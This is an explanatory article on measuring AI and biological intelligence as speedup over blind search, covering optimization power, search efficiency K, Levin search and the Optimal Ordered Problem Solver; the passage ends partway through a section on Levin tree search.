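# Measuring AI capability as speedup over blind search in program and algorithm discovery

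## What does it mean to be faster than blind search?

Many problems require finding one object that works among a very large number that do not: a program that sorts lists correctly, a molecule whose structure fits a spectrum, a proof. Anyone who can recognise a solution can in principle find one by trying possibilities until one passes the test. Blind search is the crudest form of this procedure, using neither knowledge of the task nor the scores of earlier attempts. It would take far too long for most problems of interest, but it gives a fixed baseline for measuring other methods. A solver's speedup is the expected amount of work blind search needs to solve a task, divided by the amount the solver needs for the same task. Several researchers have proposed this ratio, or its logarithm, as a measure of intelligence. It suits systems that look for programs and algorithms particularly well,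 because another program can test each attempt automatically.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), an experiment at Google, searched for machine-learning algorithms using only simple mathematical operations of the kind pupils learn by high school. Each candidate, an object that the search proposes and tests, was a short program with one part to initialise a small memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. The search space, the set of all candidates that the search could propose, contained every program of this form that could be built from 65 available operations. The evaluator, the procedure that scores a candidate, trained each program on a set of examples and then tested it on new ones.

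The density of solutions, p, is the fraction of candidates in the search space that are solutions. If blind search draws every candidate with equal probability, p is also the probability that one try succeeds. Real and colleagues estimated p by running random search for a long time and dividing the number of acceptable algorithms by the number tried. For fitting a linear relationship between inputs and an output, one of the easiest tasks in machine learning, they found about one acceptable algorithm in 10 million. On other simple tasks, good algorithms could be as rare as one in a trillion.

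### The forms of blind search and their costs

Some forms of blind search take more work than others. Alan Turing once compared random with systematic search using a puzzle small enough to work out in full: find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. There are 149 candidates, and only 81 qualifies, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81.

| Form of blind search | Rule | Expected number of tries |
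|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Step up or down by one at random, on a ring where 51 follows 199 | about 3,700 |
| Uniform sampling with replacement | Draw any of the 149 numbers each time | 149 |
| Enumeration from the top | Try 199, 198, 197 and so on | 119 |
| Uniform sampling without replacement | Draw only from numbers not yet tried | 75 |
| Enumeration from the bottom | Try 51, 52, 53 and so on | 31 |

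When there is only one solution, sampling without replacement takes about half as many tries as sampling with replacement, because the solution lies, on average, halfway through a shuffled list. With N candidates of which M are solutions, the expected number of tries without replacement is (N + 1)/(M + 1). When M is large, this is very close to N/M, the expected number with replacement, so the distinction hardly matters. The benefit of avoiding repeats also depends on what counts as a repeat. Two programs can differ in their text and behave identically, and Real and colleagues made their search four times faster by recognising such duplicates and reusing the earlier score.

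Enumeration takes a fixed number of tries, equal to the position of the first solution in the list, so its speed depends on the order. Turing pointed out that a systematic search may have to work through an enormous block with no solutions in it, whereas random sampling avoids that risk and needs no record of past tries. The random walk is the slowest form in the table because it keeps revisiting the same candidates. On a ring of N candidates with one solution, it takes (N² − 1)/6 steps on average from a random start. The slowdown is usually much smaller in spaces where each candidate has many neighbours.

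These differences change the speedup. Someone who notices that the answer must be a square number would try 64, then 81, and finish. Those same two tries are 74.5 times faster than sampling with replacement, 15.5 times faster than counting up from 51, and 1,850 times faster than the random walk. So a speedup means little without its baseline, and baselines in the literature vary. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) measures its search efficiency K against a random walk. *Learning to Trace Seiberg Dualities* (2026), a physics paper on finding chains of transformations between related theories, compares its guided searches with breadth-first search, which examines everything at one distance from the start before going further. In automated planning, "blind search" usually means a systematic search like this, with a heuristic that gives no guidance about where the goal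 is.

### From density to expected cost

For uniform sampling with replacement, the expected cost follows from the density alone. Let E be the expected number of tries up to and including the first success. The first try always costs one. With probability p it succeeds and the search ends. With probability 1 − p it fails, and because the draws are independent the searcher is then exactly where they began, with E further tries to expect. Hence

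E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

If one candidate in 10 million is a solution, blind search must test 10 million candidates on average to find one. A system that finds a solution after testing 2,000 has a speedup of 10,000,000 / 2,000 = 5,000. The base-2 logarithm of 5,000 is 12.3, so the system has 12.3 bits of speedup, where each bit halves the number of candidates tested. The same speedup is 3.7 powers of ten.

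The number of tries a blind search needs varies widely around the average. At this density, half of all blind searches succeed within 6.9 million tries, while about one in twenty still has not succeeded after 30 million. The system's result also depends on luck. About one blind search in 5,000 would succeed within 2,000 tries, so a single success that fast is good evidence that the system is not searching blindly. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the speedup, since the next run might take 200 tries or 20,000.

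The speedup should also account for candidates used in failed runs. Suppose every run uses 2,000 candidates and only half of the runs succeed. The system then needs two runs on average to succeed, which halves its speedup to 2,500. *Learning to Trace Seiberg Dualities* corrects for failures similarly, multiplying its efficiency ratio by the success rate, so a search that never succeeds scores zero.

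Counting candidates is convenient, but it doesn't measure how long a search takes. In *LeanPlan* (2026), two planning programs running without guidance examined almost the same number of states on the tasks that both solved, but one took about 1.5 times as long as the other. The gap can be far larger when one method does a lot of computation for each candidate. The software behind *AutoML-Zero* could test up to 10,000 programs a second on one processor core, so 10 million blind tries would take about 17 minutes at that rate. If a cleverer system needed only 2,000 candidates but spent one second on each, it would take 33 minutes. That is a speedup of 5,000 in candidates, but the search would take about twice as long. The speedups in candidates and in time agree more closely when evaluation takes up most of the time, as it often does in practice, because running an experiment or a long simulation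 takes much longer than proposing one.

Logarithms are useful here partly because the raw numbers run from single digits to figures with dozens of zeros. They also turn multiplication into addition. If one improvement to a system cuts its search tenfold and another cuts what remains a hundredfold, they save 3.3 and 6.6 bits, which add up to the total saving. Logarithms also suit rough data. If the estimate of how much work blind search would take is wrong by a factor of ten, the result shifts by 3.3 bits, and a large speedup still looks large. The drawback is that logarithms make large differences in computation look small. A system with 12 bits of speedup needs twice as much computation as one with 13.

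### Finding a fast algorithm and finding an algorithm fast

In this field, "speedup" also commonly means how much faster a discovered program runs than the one it replaces. Suppose the system in the example was looking for a better sorting routine and found one that runs 1.2 times as fast as the old one. The 1.2 measures how much faster the routine runs, while the 5,000 measures how much faster the system found it than blind search would have. If blind search had found the same routine after 10 million tries, the routine would still run 1.2 times as fast, but the search speedup would be 1. Reports on discovery systems such as AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with language models, tend to give running-time gains because running time is what users save, but these gains don't measure how efficiently the system searched.

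The measured speedup over blind search depends on how much faster a routine must run to count as a solution. If a 5 percent gain is enough, solutions are fairly common and blind search needs relatively few attempts to find one. Requiring a 20 percent gain lowers the density of solutions, p, and so raises the number of attempts needed. For any task with a graded score, the density and therefore the speedup are undefined until someone sets a threshold.

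Once a threshold is set, the relevant cost is what the system spent to reach it, which a final score does not show. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to improve a model by working on its training data, agents with similar final scores had spent very different amounts. One agent had raised its model's score from 7.87 to 15.73 percent by the time it had spent $45.28 on training, and its later candidate, at $69.07, scored only 13.48 percent. For a threshold of 15 percent, the relevant cost is therefore $45.28.

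*Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (2026) avoids thresholds. It averages the best score so far over the whole budget, so earlier finds raise the average, and divides this average by the run's best score to get a "convergence ratio". A ratio of 1 means that the search found its best candidate on the first try. This can happen even when that candidate is mediocre, so the ratio describes the pace of a run and cannot replace a comparison with blind search.

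### From Turing to Dendral

The idea behind the measure goes back to at least 1948, when Turing suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made this view more exact in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They held that to state a problem is to specify a test for solutions and a generator of possible ones. A generator that offers B choices at each of D steps can produce B^D sequences, so ten choices at each of seven steps give 10 million. They wrote that the task of intelligence is "to avert the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search".

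Newell and Simon added that the amount of search a system performs does not measure its intelligence. Chess programs of the time sometimes searched trees of a million branches, while grandmasters, who played far better, seldom explored more than a hundred. In their view, something is a problem because of the search it would require of someone who did not apply intelligence to it, and blind cost measures how large that search would be.

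They also point out in their lecture that if solutions are scattered through the space at random, with no pattern for a generator to exploit, no system can do better than random search except by luck. A speedup therefore depends on the structure of the space as well as on the searcher. Simon had earlier illustrated this with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ tries on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 500, a speedup of 10¹⁷, or about 56 bits.

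In 1977 Douglas Lenat, who wrote an early program for discovering mathematical concepts, traced intelligence to "very efficient searching of an a priori immense space". In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) defined intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution rapidly in "what appears a priori (to observers) to be an immense search space". They credited that power mainly to specific knowledge. Their main example was Dendral, a 1960s program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound, C₂₀H₄₃N, they listed how many structures the program still had to consider as its builders added knowledge. The last column converts each reduction into bits.

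| Knowledge added | Structures left | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space only | 42,867,912 | |
| Valences of the atoms | 14,715,814 | 1.5 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 | 3.5 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 0.3 |
| Rules for interpreting magnetic resonance (NMR) data | 1 | 20.0 |

Lenat and Feigenbaum described this as speeding up a blind search by a factor of 43 million, or about 25 bits. That slightly overstates the speedup. A blind search that never repeats itself would find the one right structure halfway through the list on average, which takes off one bit. Starting from the structures that respect the valences, as any chemist would, takes off another 1.5 bits. The figure also leaves out the work of extracting the rules from human experts, which the builders did once and which can be spread over every later problem.

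The authors saw the weak point of their definition, its dependence on what the observer knows, and offered a cynical version of it: "Intelligence is in the eye of the (uninformed) beholder." To someone who already has the NMR rules, the space contains a single structure, so there is nothing to search. In a 2008 essay, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called their definition about as close as one could get to his own without measuring optimization power in bits. His base case was simple random selection, which removes the observer's knowledge from the comparison, but someone still has to choose the space to select from.

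## Which formulas turn a search speedup into a measure of intelligence?

Yudkowsky's optimization power measures how rare an equally good outcome would be under random selection. He set it out in two essays of 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. The calculation needs a way of counting the possible outcomes and a ranking of them by the system's own preferences. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved, and divide by the total. The resulting fraction, q, is the chance that a random selection would do at least as well, and

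optimization power = log₂(1/q).

If a system achieves the second best of eight possible outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good, so q is 1/4 and the optimization power is 2 bits. An outcome that chance would match or beat once in a million tries scores about 20 bits. When some outcomes are likelier than others to begin with, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of these formulas, defines q as the probability of doing at least this well if the system does nothing or takes some default action.

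In the previous section's example, one candidate in 10 million is a solution, and a system finds one after testing 2,000. The system's optimization power is log₂(10,000,000), or 23.3 bits. It would be the same if the system had tested 20 candidates or 20 billion, because the formula does not include search effort.

Yudkowsky wanted to compare minds with very different goals, and also processes such as natural selection that are not minds. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he argued that IQ tests are unsuitable because they take human abilities as the standard. He also rejected the average utility that a system achieves, because utility has no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to every utility, or multiplying them all by 5, describes the same preferences. Rarity avoids this problem because it depends only on how outcomes are ranked. With a random baseline, a system also gets credit for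 finding solutions that seem obvious to people but that a chimpanzee would struggle to find.

The number of bits also measures how surprising the outcome would be without an optimizer, so Yudkowsky treats a high score as evidence that there was one. One commenter on the essay pointed out that this depends on what optimizers usually achieve. If any optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there was none, even though the probability of doing that well by chance is only 1 in 1,024.

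### Charging for effort

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, not as optimization power alone. Efficiency matters because blind search can reach any level of optimization power if it runs long enough. The best of n random candidates scores roughly log₂ n bits, so doubling the number of tries adds about one bit. A commenter on *Optimization* objected that if time and evaluations don't count against an algorithm, the "best" one is usually exhaustive search.

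The same objection came up in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. One reply was that the measure already accounts for limited resources because it scores only what a system achieves. An AI that will be destroyed in a year unless it produces something would score zero if it spent the year on an exhaustive search. This works for a particular system with particular hardware and a deadline, but it doesn't give a search method a score of its own, since the same exhaustive search would score higher after ten years than after ten minutes.

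Yudkowsky's own suggestion was to divide optimization power by the resources used. That could mean dividing the bits, which in the example gives 23.3/2,000, or about 0.012 bits per candidate. Or it could mean dividing the improbability before taking the logarithm, which gives the speedup of 5,000. In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction:

bits of speedup = optimization power − log₂(candidates tested) = 23.3 − 11.0 = 12.3.

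Dividing the bits by the work and subtracting the logarithm of the work can give very different results. Yudkowsky imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits on the same task with two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per operation, but the second mind hit a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice the work, so its speedup is 39 bits larger. He used the example to show that dividing the bits is naive. Subtracting the logarithm of the work handles this case correctly.

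### Search efficiency K

Chis-Ciure and Levin included the resources a search uses in their definition from the start. They were responding to a dispute in biology over whether organisms without brains can be intelligent. Sceptics hold that words such as "memory" and "decision" are metaphors when biologists apply them to cells. Chis-Ciure and Levin wanted a quantity that researchers could calculate for any organism and that could turn out to be low. They chose chance as the baseline because it requires no assumptions about brains, species or scale.

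They first describe the task as a problem space with five parts:

- the states the system can be in, including its starting states and goal states;
- the operators, or moves from one state to another, each with a cost;
- the constraints, which rule out physically impossible moves;
- an evaluation, which scores states by the system's own goals;
- a horizon, the number of steps the system can look ahead.

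The blind cost, τ_blind, is the expected total cost of reaching a goal state by a random walk that chooses among the permitted moves without bias. The agent's cost, τ_agent, is the same expectation for the system itself. Then

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent).

A system at chance level has a K of 0, and each additional unit means a tenfold reduction in search effort, or 3.32 bits. If every candidate in the 10-million example is one step from every other and every step takes the same effort, the random walk amounts to uniform sampling, and K is log₁₀(5,000) ≈ 3.7. Dembski and Marks's active information is a similar logarithm, but it compares probabilities of success instead of search effort.

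Chis-Ciure and Levin also show that K adds up over independent stages of a search, provided that the overall cost ratio is the product of the stages' ratios, which is a strict condition. Suppose a task has two stages, each of which takes 1,000 tries blindly and 10 for the agent, so that K is 2 for each. If a searcher can tell when the first stage is finished, the whole task takes 2,000 tries blindly and 20 for the agent, and K is still 2. K rises to 4 only if the costs multiply, to a million tries blindly and 100 for the agent, which happens when neither searcher gets any signal until both stages are right.

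### The amoeba and the flatworm

The first of Chis-Ciure and Levin's two biological cases is the soil amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which finds food by following a chemical gradient. The cell has to travel 100 µm, about ten times its own length. They estimated how long a blind search would take by dividing the distance squared by D, the rate at which such cells spread out when they wander at random. D is 30 to 40 µm² per minute, which gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. By their figures, a cell following the gradient takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times faster and K is 2.18 to 2.30. Another common formula for random walks divides by 2D, which would halve the ratio.

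The 100-second estimate looks too short. Elsewhere, the paper describes the cell as extending a pseudopod of about 3 µm roughly every 15 seconds. If each one carried the cell forward by its full length, 100 µm would take about 500 seconds, the ratio would be 30 to 40, and K would be about 1.5 or 1.6. The paper's blind-search time is roughly how long a wandering cell needs to get 100 µm away in any direction. Finding one particular patch of food would take longer, which would raise the ratio.

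In the second case, barium chloride in the water destroys the heads of about 83 percent of planarian flatworms within three days, but by day 37 the worms have grown new heads that tolerate the chemical. About 2,700 gene transcripts, 2 percent of the total, differ in activity between the new heads and normal ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires changing the right ten of these, which leaves 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. They also assume that 100,000 stem cells each try one combination every 30 hours. Trying every combination would take 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, while the worms take 3.2 million seconds, so K is about 21.

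They call this estimate extremely conservative, since many more than ten genes changed and the calculation ignores other kinds of regulation. But the result depends almost entirely on the choice of ten genes. The same calculation gives a K of 8.6 with five genes and 43.7 with twenty. It also assumes that only one combination works. If a million did, K would drop by about 6.

Even if K really is 21, the worm's method could be very simple. If each correct change helps a little by itself, just as each dial in Simon's defective safe clicked when set correctly, the 100,000 stem cells could test all 2,700 genes separately in a single 30-hour round. K measures how much less work the worm did than blind search would have, but a modest amount of feedback may be enough to explain the difference.

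Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K is "only as good as the null model", which is the blind random walk used as a baseline. The walk has to operate in the same problem space as the agent, with the same permitted moves and costs. For a small circuit of 10,000 neurons, they ask whether the walk should run through connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of spikes. Each choice gives a different K. They consider the formula useful partly because using it requires researchers to state such choices openly.

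### The best of N random options

The same information can be expressed as N, the number of random options someone would have to draw for the best of them to be as good as the observed outcome. An outcome in the top ten-millionth fits best with N = 10 million, which again gives an optimization power of log₂ N = 23.3 bits. Dividing N by the number of candidates the system actually tested gives the speedup. But a single outcome determines N only loosely, since any N between about 600,000 and 44 million makes that outcome at least a seventh as likely as N = 10 million does.

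The best-of-N reading also connects optimization power to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Describe each option by u, the share of all options that are worse than it. For a single random draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N draws has a u below x only if all N draws do, which has probability x^N. Its probability density is therefore N·x^(N−1), compared with a density of 1 for the single draw. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, taken over the best-of-N distribution:

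KL = ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u).

The average of ln u for the best of N is −1/N, so

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 1 this is zero, because keeping the best of one draw selects nothing. For large N it is almost exactly ln N − 1. The natural logarithm gives the answer in units of 1.44 bits, so for N = 10 million the divergence is 21.8 bits, 1.4 bits below the optimization power. It is lower because the best of 10 million random draws misses the top ten-millionth about 37 percent of the time. The formula assumes that no two options tie, so it suits graded scores better than pass or fail.

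| Measure | After 2,000 candidates | After 4,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | 23.3 bits | 23.3 bits |
| KL divergence of the matching best-of-N | 21.8 bits | 21.8 bits |
| Optimization power per candidate | 0.012 bits | 0.006 bits |
| Bits of speedup | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Search efficiency K | 3.7 | 3.4 |

### Faster hardware, wealth and Hanson's production function

A system running on a computer that is ten times faster will find solutions sooner, but few people would call it more intelligent. Its optimization power under a fixed deadline goes up, because it can test more candidates. Its speedup in candidates stays the same, and so does its speedup in seconds if the blind search also runs on the new computer. Similarly, an amoeba in which every process ran twice as fast would have the same K, because it would also wander twice as fast. But if researchers time the blind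 search on an old machine and the system on a new one, they will count the faster hardware as better searching.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a broader form of this objection in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*. He wrote that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals, and asked what distinguishes them from intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that his next essay, on efficiency, would deal with that. Hanson was not satisfied with dividing by resources either. He proposed a production function, which economists use to describe how a factory's output depends on its labour, machines and materials. For a mind, it would relate output on a task to all the inputs and the system's features. One could then ask how much output rises when one input increases slightly.

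Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by resources was "handwaving", but he thought production functions had problems too. Many of the inputs and outputs of thinking are information, which can't be added up like tonnes of steel because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Market prices could put everything on one scale, but then the measure would depend on the market's own intelligence. He would settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This is enough to rank human engineers above evolution, since he was confident that they would produce far better designs given the same 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments.

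Hanson's proposal is more practical for program search than this exchange suggests. The inputs are candidates or computing time, which are easy to count, and one evaluator scores all the outputs. The production function of blind search is also known, since each doubling of the tries adds one bit of optimization power. A researcher can plot a system's optimization power against its budget and read the speedup at any point from the curve's height above the line for blind search.

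The whole curve shows how speedup changes as solutions get rarer, which a single speedup can't show. Suppose two systems each need 2,000 candidates to find a one-in-10-million solution, a speedup of 5,000. To find a one-in-a-billion solution, the first needs 200,000 candidates and the second needs 4,000. The first system's speedup is still 5,000, but the second's has risen to 250,000.

### Rarity and value

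Armstrong's main objection in *How to measure optimisation power* was that optimization power measures how hard a solution is to find by chance and leaves out how good it is. He wrote that an AI "is not one to fear" if it finds a solution ten thousand bits rarer than the best human one but only slightly better.

Commenters replied that this is not a flaw in the measure, because the problem itself determines how much value each further bit adds. Suppose solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is then enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The reply is a sound defence of the formula, but Armstrong's practical point still holds, since nobody can tell from the number of bits alone how much a system's success matters. The same is true of K and the speedup.

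The review *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a formula that reflects how much better one outcome is than another. Achieving the second best of three outcomes seems more impressive when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst, but a ranking doesn't distinguish the two cases. One idea is to replace the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved with the share of expected utility that comes from them. If eight equally likely outcomes have utilities 0 to 7 and a system achieves 6, the top two outcomes contribute 13 of the total of 28, which gives log₂(28/13), or 1.1 bits. Adding 3 to every utility leaves the preferences unchanged but raises the result to 1.5 bits.

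Measuring every utility from the worst outcome fixes that, but the score then depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome could never happen. Adding an impossible ninth outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises the score from 1.1 to 2.0 bits. The top two outcomes then make up almost exactly a quarter of the total, so the formula gives practically the same score as the plain ranking it was supposed to improve on.

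The review also examines a construction by John Wentworth, which turns each utility u into a probability proportional to 2^u. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising cross-entropy, which is measured in bits. The equivalence is exact, but it does not set a scale. The difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their expected utilities, so doubling all the utilities doubles the difference in bits.

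A commenter on the review doubted that optimization needs utilities at all. In this view, only an agent that must choose between gambles needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, and a process such as natural selection just moves things up a ranking. Matt MacDermott, who had worked on the review, later co-wrote *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which adapts a method for inferring goals from behaviour. The resulting measure is of how far a system's behaviour is directed at a goal, not how quickly the system finds solutions. It can use a known utility function or a whole class of possible ones.

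### Rarity and difficulty

A solution can be extremely rare and still very easy to find. One commenter on Armstrong's post compared subtraction with the satisfiability problem, in which the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The two tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at each. A pocket calculator doing subtraction would then score as many bits as a machine that could solve every satisfiability problem quickly, which no known method is guaranteed to do.

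A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gave a more extreme case: outputting 10 million bits that are all the same. Only two outputs qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, more than composing a pleasant song of the same length, because far more outputs count as pleasant songs. Accounting for effort doesn't help, because a program of a few lines produces a right output on its first try, so its speedup is just as enormous. Yudkowsky replied that the task seems easy only because people see the pattern at once, and that it would be very hard for someone who had to try outputs at random. To capture this difference, he suggested asking how easy it is to find an algorithm that solves the problem.

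A measure by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel makes a comparison of this kind. It appears in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), a mathematical theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. They compare policies, where a policy is a complete rule for how to act after any sequence of observations. Each policy π has an expected loss L(π), which depends on the agent's goals and on assumptions about what the world is like. If π* is the policy that the agent follows, its intelligence is

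g = −log Pr[L(π) ≤ L(π*)],

where π is a policy drawn at random from a chosen baseline. This is optimization power with policies in the place of outcomes. The sizes of the losses matter because they determine which gambles are worth taking, but multiplying every loss by 5 leaves g unchanged. The measure therefore avoids the problem of scale that defeated the utility-based formulas.

Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that gives simpler policies a higher probability. If this baseline draws programs at random, with each extra bit of length halving the probability, a 300-bit program has a probability of about 2⁻³⁰⁰. The policy it carries out then scores at most about 300 bits, however rare its output is among all possible outputs, so printing 10 million identical bits scores very low. Like optimization power, g doesn't account for effort. Kosoy and Appel expect that an agent could reach an arbitrarily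 high score through brute-force search over policies.

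## What does Levin search guarantee, and what does learning add?

Kosoy and Appel's suggested baseline makes simpler policies more likely. Leonid Levin, a computer scientist (not the Levin of search efficiency K), designed a search with the same preference in 1973. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives shorter ones more time, and stops when one outputs a solution. It counts as blind search because it needs no knowledge of the task except a way to check answers. It takes at most a fixed multiple of the time the best program for the task would take. That multiple is usually astronomical, but learning can shrink it.

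### How Levin search works

A search over programs can't simply run each one to the end, because some programs never stop and no general method can pick them all out in advance. Levin search gets around this by working in phases:

1. Set a budget of B computing steps, starting with B = 1.
2. Run every program p for at most B × 2^(−|p|) steps, where |p| is the length of p in bits.
3. Check every output with the evaluator, and charge the time for the check to the program that produced it.
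4. Stop if an output passes. Otherwise double B and start again.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. A program whose share is less than one step does not run until a later phase.

| Budget B | Steps for a 5-bit program | Steps for a 10-bit program | Steps for a 20-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| 32,768 | 1,024 | 32 | 0 |
| 1,048,576 | 32,768 | 1,024 | 1 |

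No program may be the beginning of another, as with telephone numbers. The shares 2^(−|p|) then add up to at most 1, so no phase exceeds its budget.

Suppose that program p produces a solution, and that running it and checking its output takes t(p) steps. It finishes in the first phase in which B × 2^(−|p|) is at least t(p), so B must be at least 2^|p| t(p). Because the budget doubles each time, B is less than twice that amount when the program finishes. All the earlier phases together cost less than B. Ignoring the overhead of switching between programs,

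total steps < 4 × 2^|p| t(p).

The bound holds for every program that solves the task, so the best trade-off between length and running time sets the cost. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, gives the usual definition of this trade-off, the time-bounded complexity Kt:

Kt = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t(p) among programs that produce the solution.

Levin search takes at most a constant times 2^Kt steps, and Silva proves a nearly matching lower bound for certain kinds of search. If Levin search is the blind baseline, a system's speedup in bits is roughly Kt minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it used.

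Using Levin search as the baseline resolves one of the odd cases from the previous section, in which 10 million identical bits scored 9,999,999 bits for rarity. A program of perhaps 100 bits can print them in about 10 million steps, so their Kt is at most about 123. Against this baseline, a solver gets no credit for avoiding search that a short program already makes unnecessary.

### The cost of a longer program

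Suppose a 20-bit program solves one task, a 60-bit program solves another, and each program runs for 1,000 steps. The Kt values are about 30 and 70. Searching for the 20-bit program takes 2^20 × 1,000 steps, or about a billion, which is about one second on a machine that executes a billion steps a second. Searching for the 60-bit program takes 2^60 × 1,000 steps, or about 1.15 × 10²¹, which is about 36,500 years on the same machine. Repeating the phases can make either search up to four times longer.

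A 60-bit program is still tiny. In a language with 73 equally likely instructions, each instruction takes about 6.2 bits, so 60 bits are not quite enough for ten of them. A computer a thousand times faster extends the search by only ten bits, which is less than two instructions. Silva gives a natural example of a short program well out of range. Rule 30 is a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells. Its centre column looks chaotic, yet a 74.5-bit program outputs the column's first 500 values. Even if that program ran in a single step, the bound would be about 2.7 × 10²² steps.

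The guarantee sounds better than it is because the factor 2^|p| doesn't depend on the size of the problem. If a program sorts any list of k items in f(k) steps, Levin search also sorts it in at most a constant times f(k) steps, however long the list. Computer scientists often ignore constants when they compare how methods scale, but this one is too large to ignore. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) opens a chapter with a remark in which Levin acknowledged this: "Only math nerds would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite." Marcus Hutter later designed a search that reduces the multiplying factor to below 5, but it also searches for proofs that programs are correct and fast, which adds a fixed delay that may be just as impractical.

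### Giving useful programs shorter codes

Levin search can divide its time according to any probability distribution P over programs, not just by length, and the bound becomes 4 t(p)/P(p). A probability corresponds to a code length of −log₂ P(p) bits, so doubling a program's probability shortens its code by one bit and halves the bound. Learning can therefore speed up a search by moving probability towards the programs that will solve future tasks.

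Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, trace this idea to Ray Solomonoff, who observed in the 1980s that experience lets a solver describe useful programs more briefly, even for new tasks, because new solutions reuse parts of old ones. Suppose a language has 64 equally likely instructions of 6 bits each, and solutions often contain the same routine of eight instructions. Writing out the routine takes 48 bits. If the solver adds it to the language as a 65th instruction, it takes just over 6 bits, which makes the search for a program that uses it about 4 trillion times shorter. Every other instruction becomes about 0.02 bits longer.

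The order of the tasks matters too. Finding a 60-bit program in a single search takes on the order of 2^60 tries. If its first 30 bits solve an easier task, a solver can find them in about 2^30 tries, keep them, and then find the other 30 in about 2^30 more. Solomonoff used the term "conceptual jump size" for the amount of search needed to get from known solutions to a new one. A training sequence works if every jump is small enough for the available computer.

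### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues tried to make Levin search learn by raising the probability of each program that succeeded. But a change that suited one task could slow down the search on the next. The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) limits this slowdown by spending half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful program and half on programs with new beginnings. It also stores every successful program permanently. New programs can call or copy this stored code, and they can change the probabilities of the instructions that come after them, so OOPS searches for better ways to search as well as for solutions. Schmidhuber calculates that OOPS is about 8 times slower than an ideal method, which would never spend more time on a program than its probability times the total search time.

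The main test was the Towers of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With k disks it takes at least 2^k − 1 moves. Starting from 71 basic instructions, OOPS could not solve the puzzle for more than three disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then gave it 30 easier tasks first, writing n ones followed by n twos for each n up to 30. After about 0.3 days it had found a short program that calls itself and works for any n. Within a few more days it found a ten-instruction program that solves Hanoi for any number of disks. The 30-disk solution has more than a billion moves.

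The first three instructions of the Hanoi program don't call the earlier solution but raise the probabilities of the instructions in it, some of which are also useful for Hanoi. The remaining seven solve the puzzle. Those seven alone had a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, compared with 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ for the full ten-instruction program. The practice tasks therefore made success about 2,000 times as likely per try, a gain of 11 bits. Schmidhuber puts the speedup at a factor of roughly 1,000, which cut the search from several years to a few days.

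Human choices contributed more than this. Schmidhuber picked the practice tasks and raised the probabilities of a few relevant instructions by hand before each set. If the language had contained only the seven different instructions that the Hanoi solution needs, the solution's probability would have been 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, a gain of nearly 25 bits with no practice.

Schmidhuber also estimated what OOPS could do on a computer with the mass of the Sun, running at the physical limit of computation. It might find an additional 200-bit program in a minute if that program ran for 10²⁰ steps, but it would fail to find an additional program of 300 bits.

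### Levin tree search

Many problems require a sequence of moves instead of a program. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) adapted Levin's method to these problems in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*. Their algorithm, Levin tree search, uses a policy that gives each possible move a probability. The probability π of a path is the product of the probabilities of its moves. The algorithm always extends the path with the lowest d/π, where d is the number of positions on the path. If it used probability alone, it might follow an endless path of fairly likely moves and never return to a slightly less likely path that leads to the goal.

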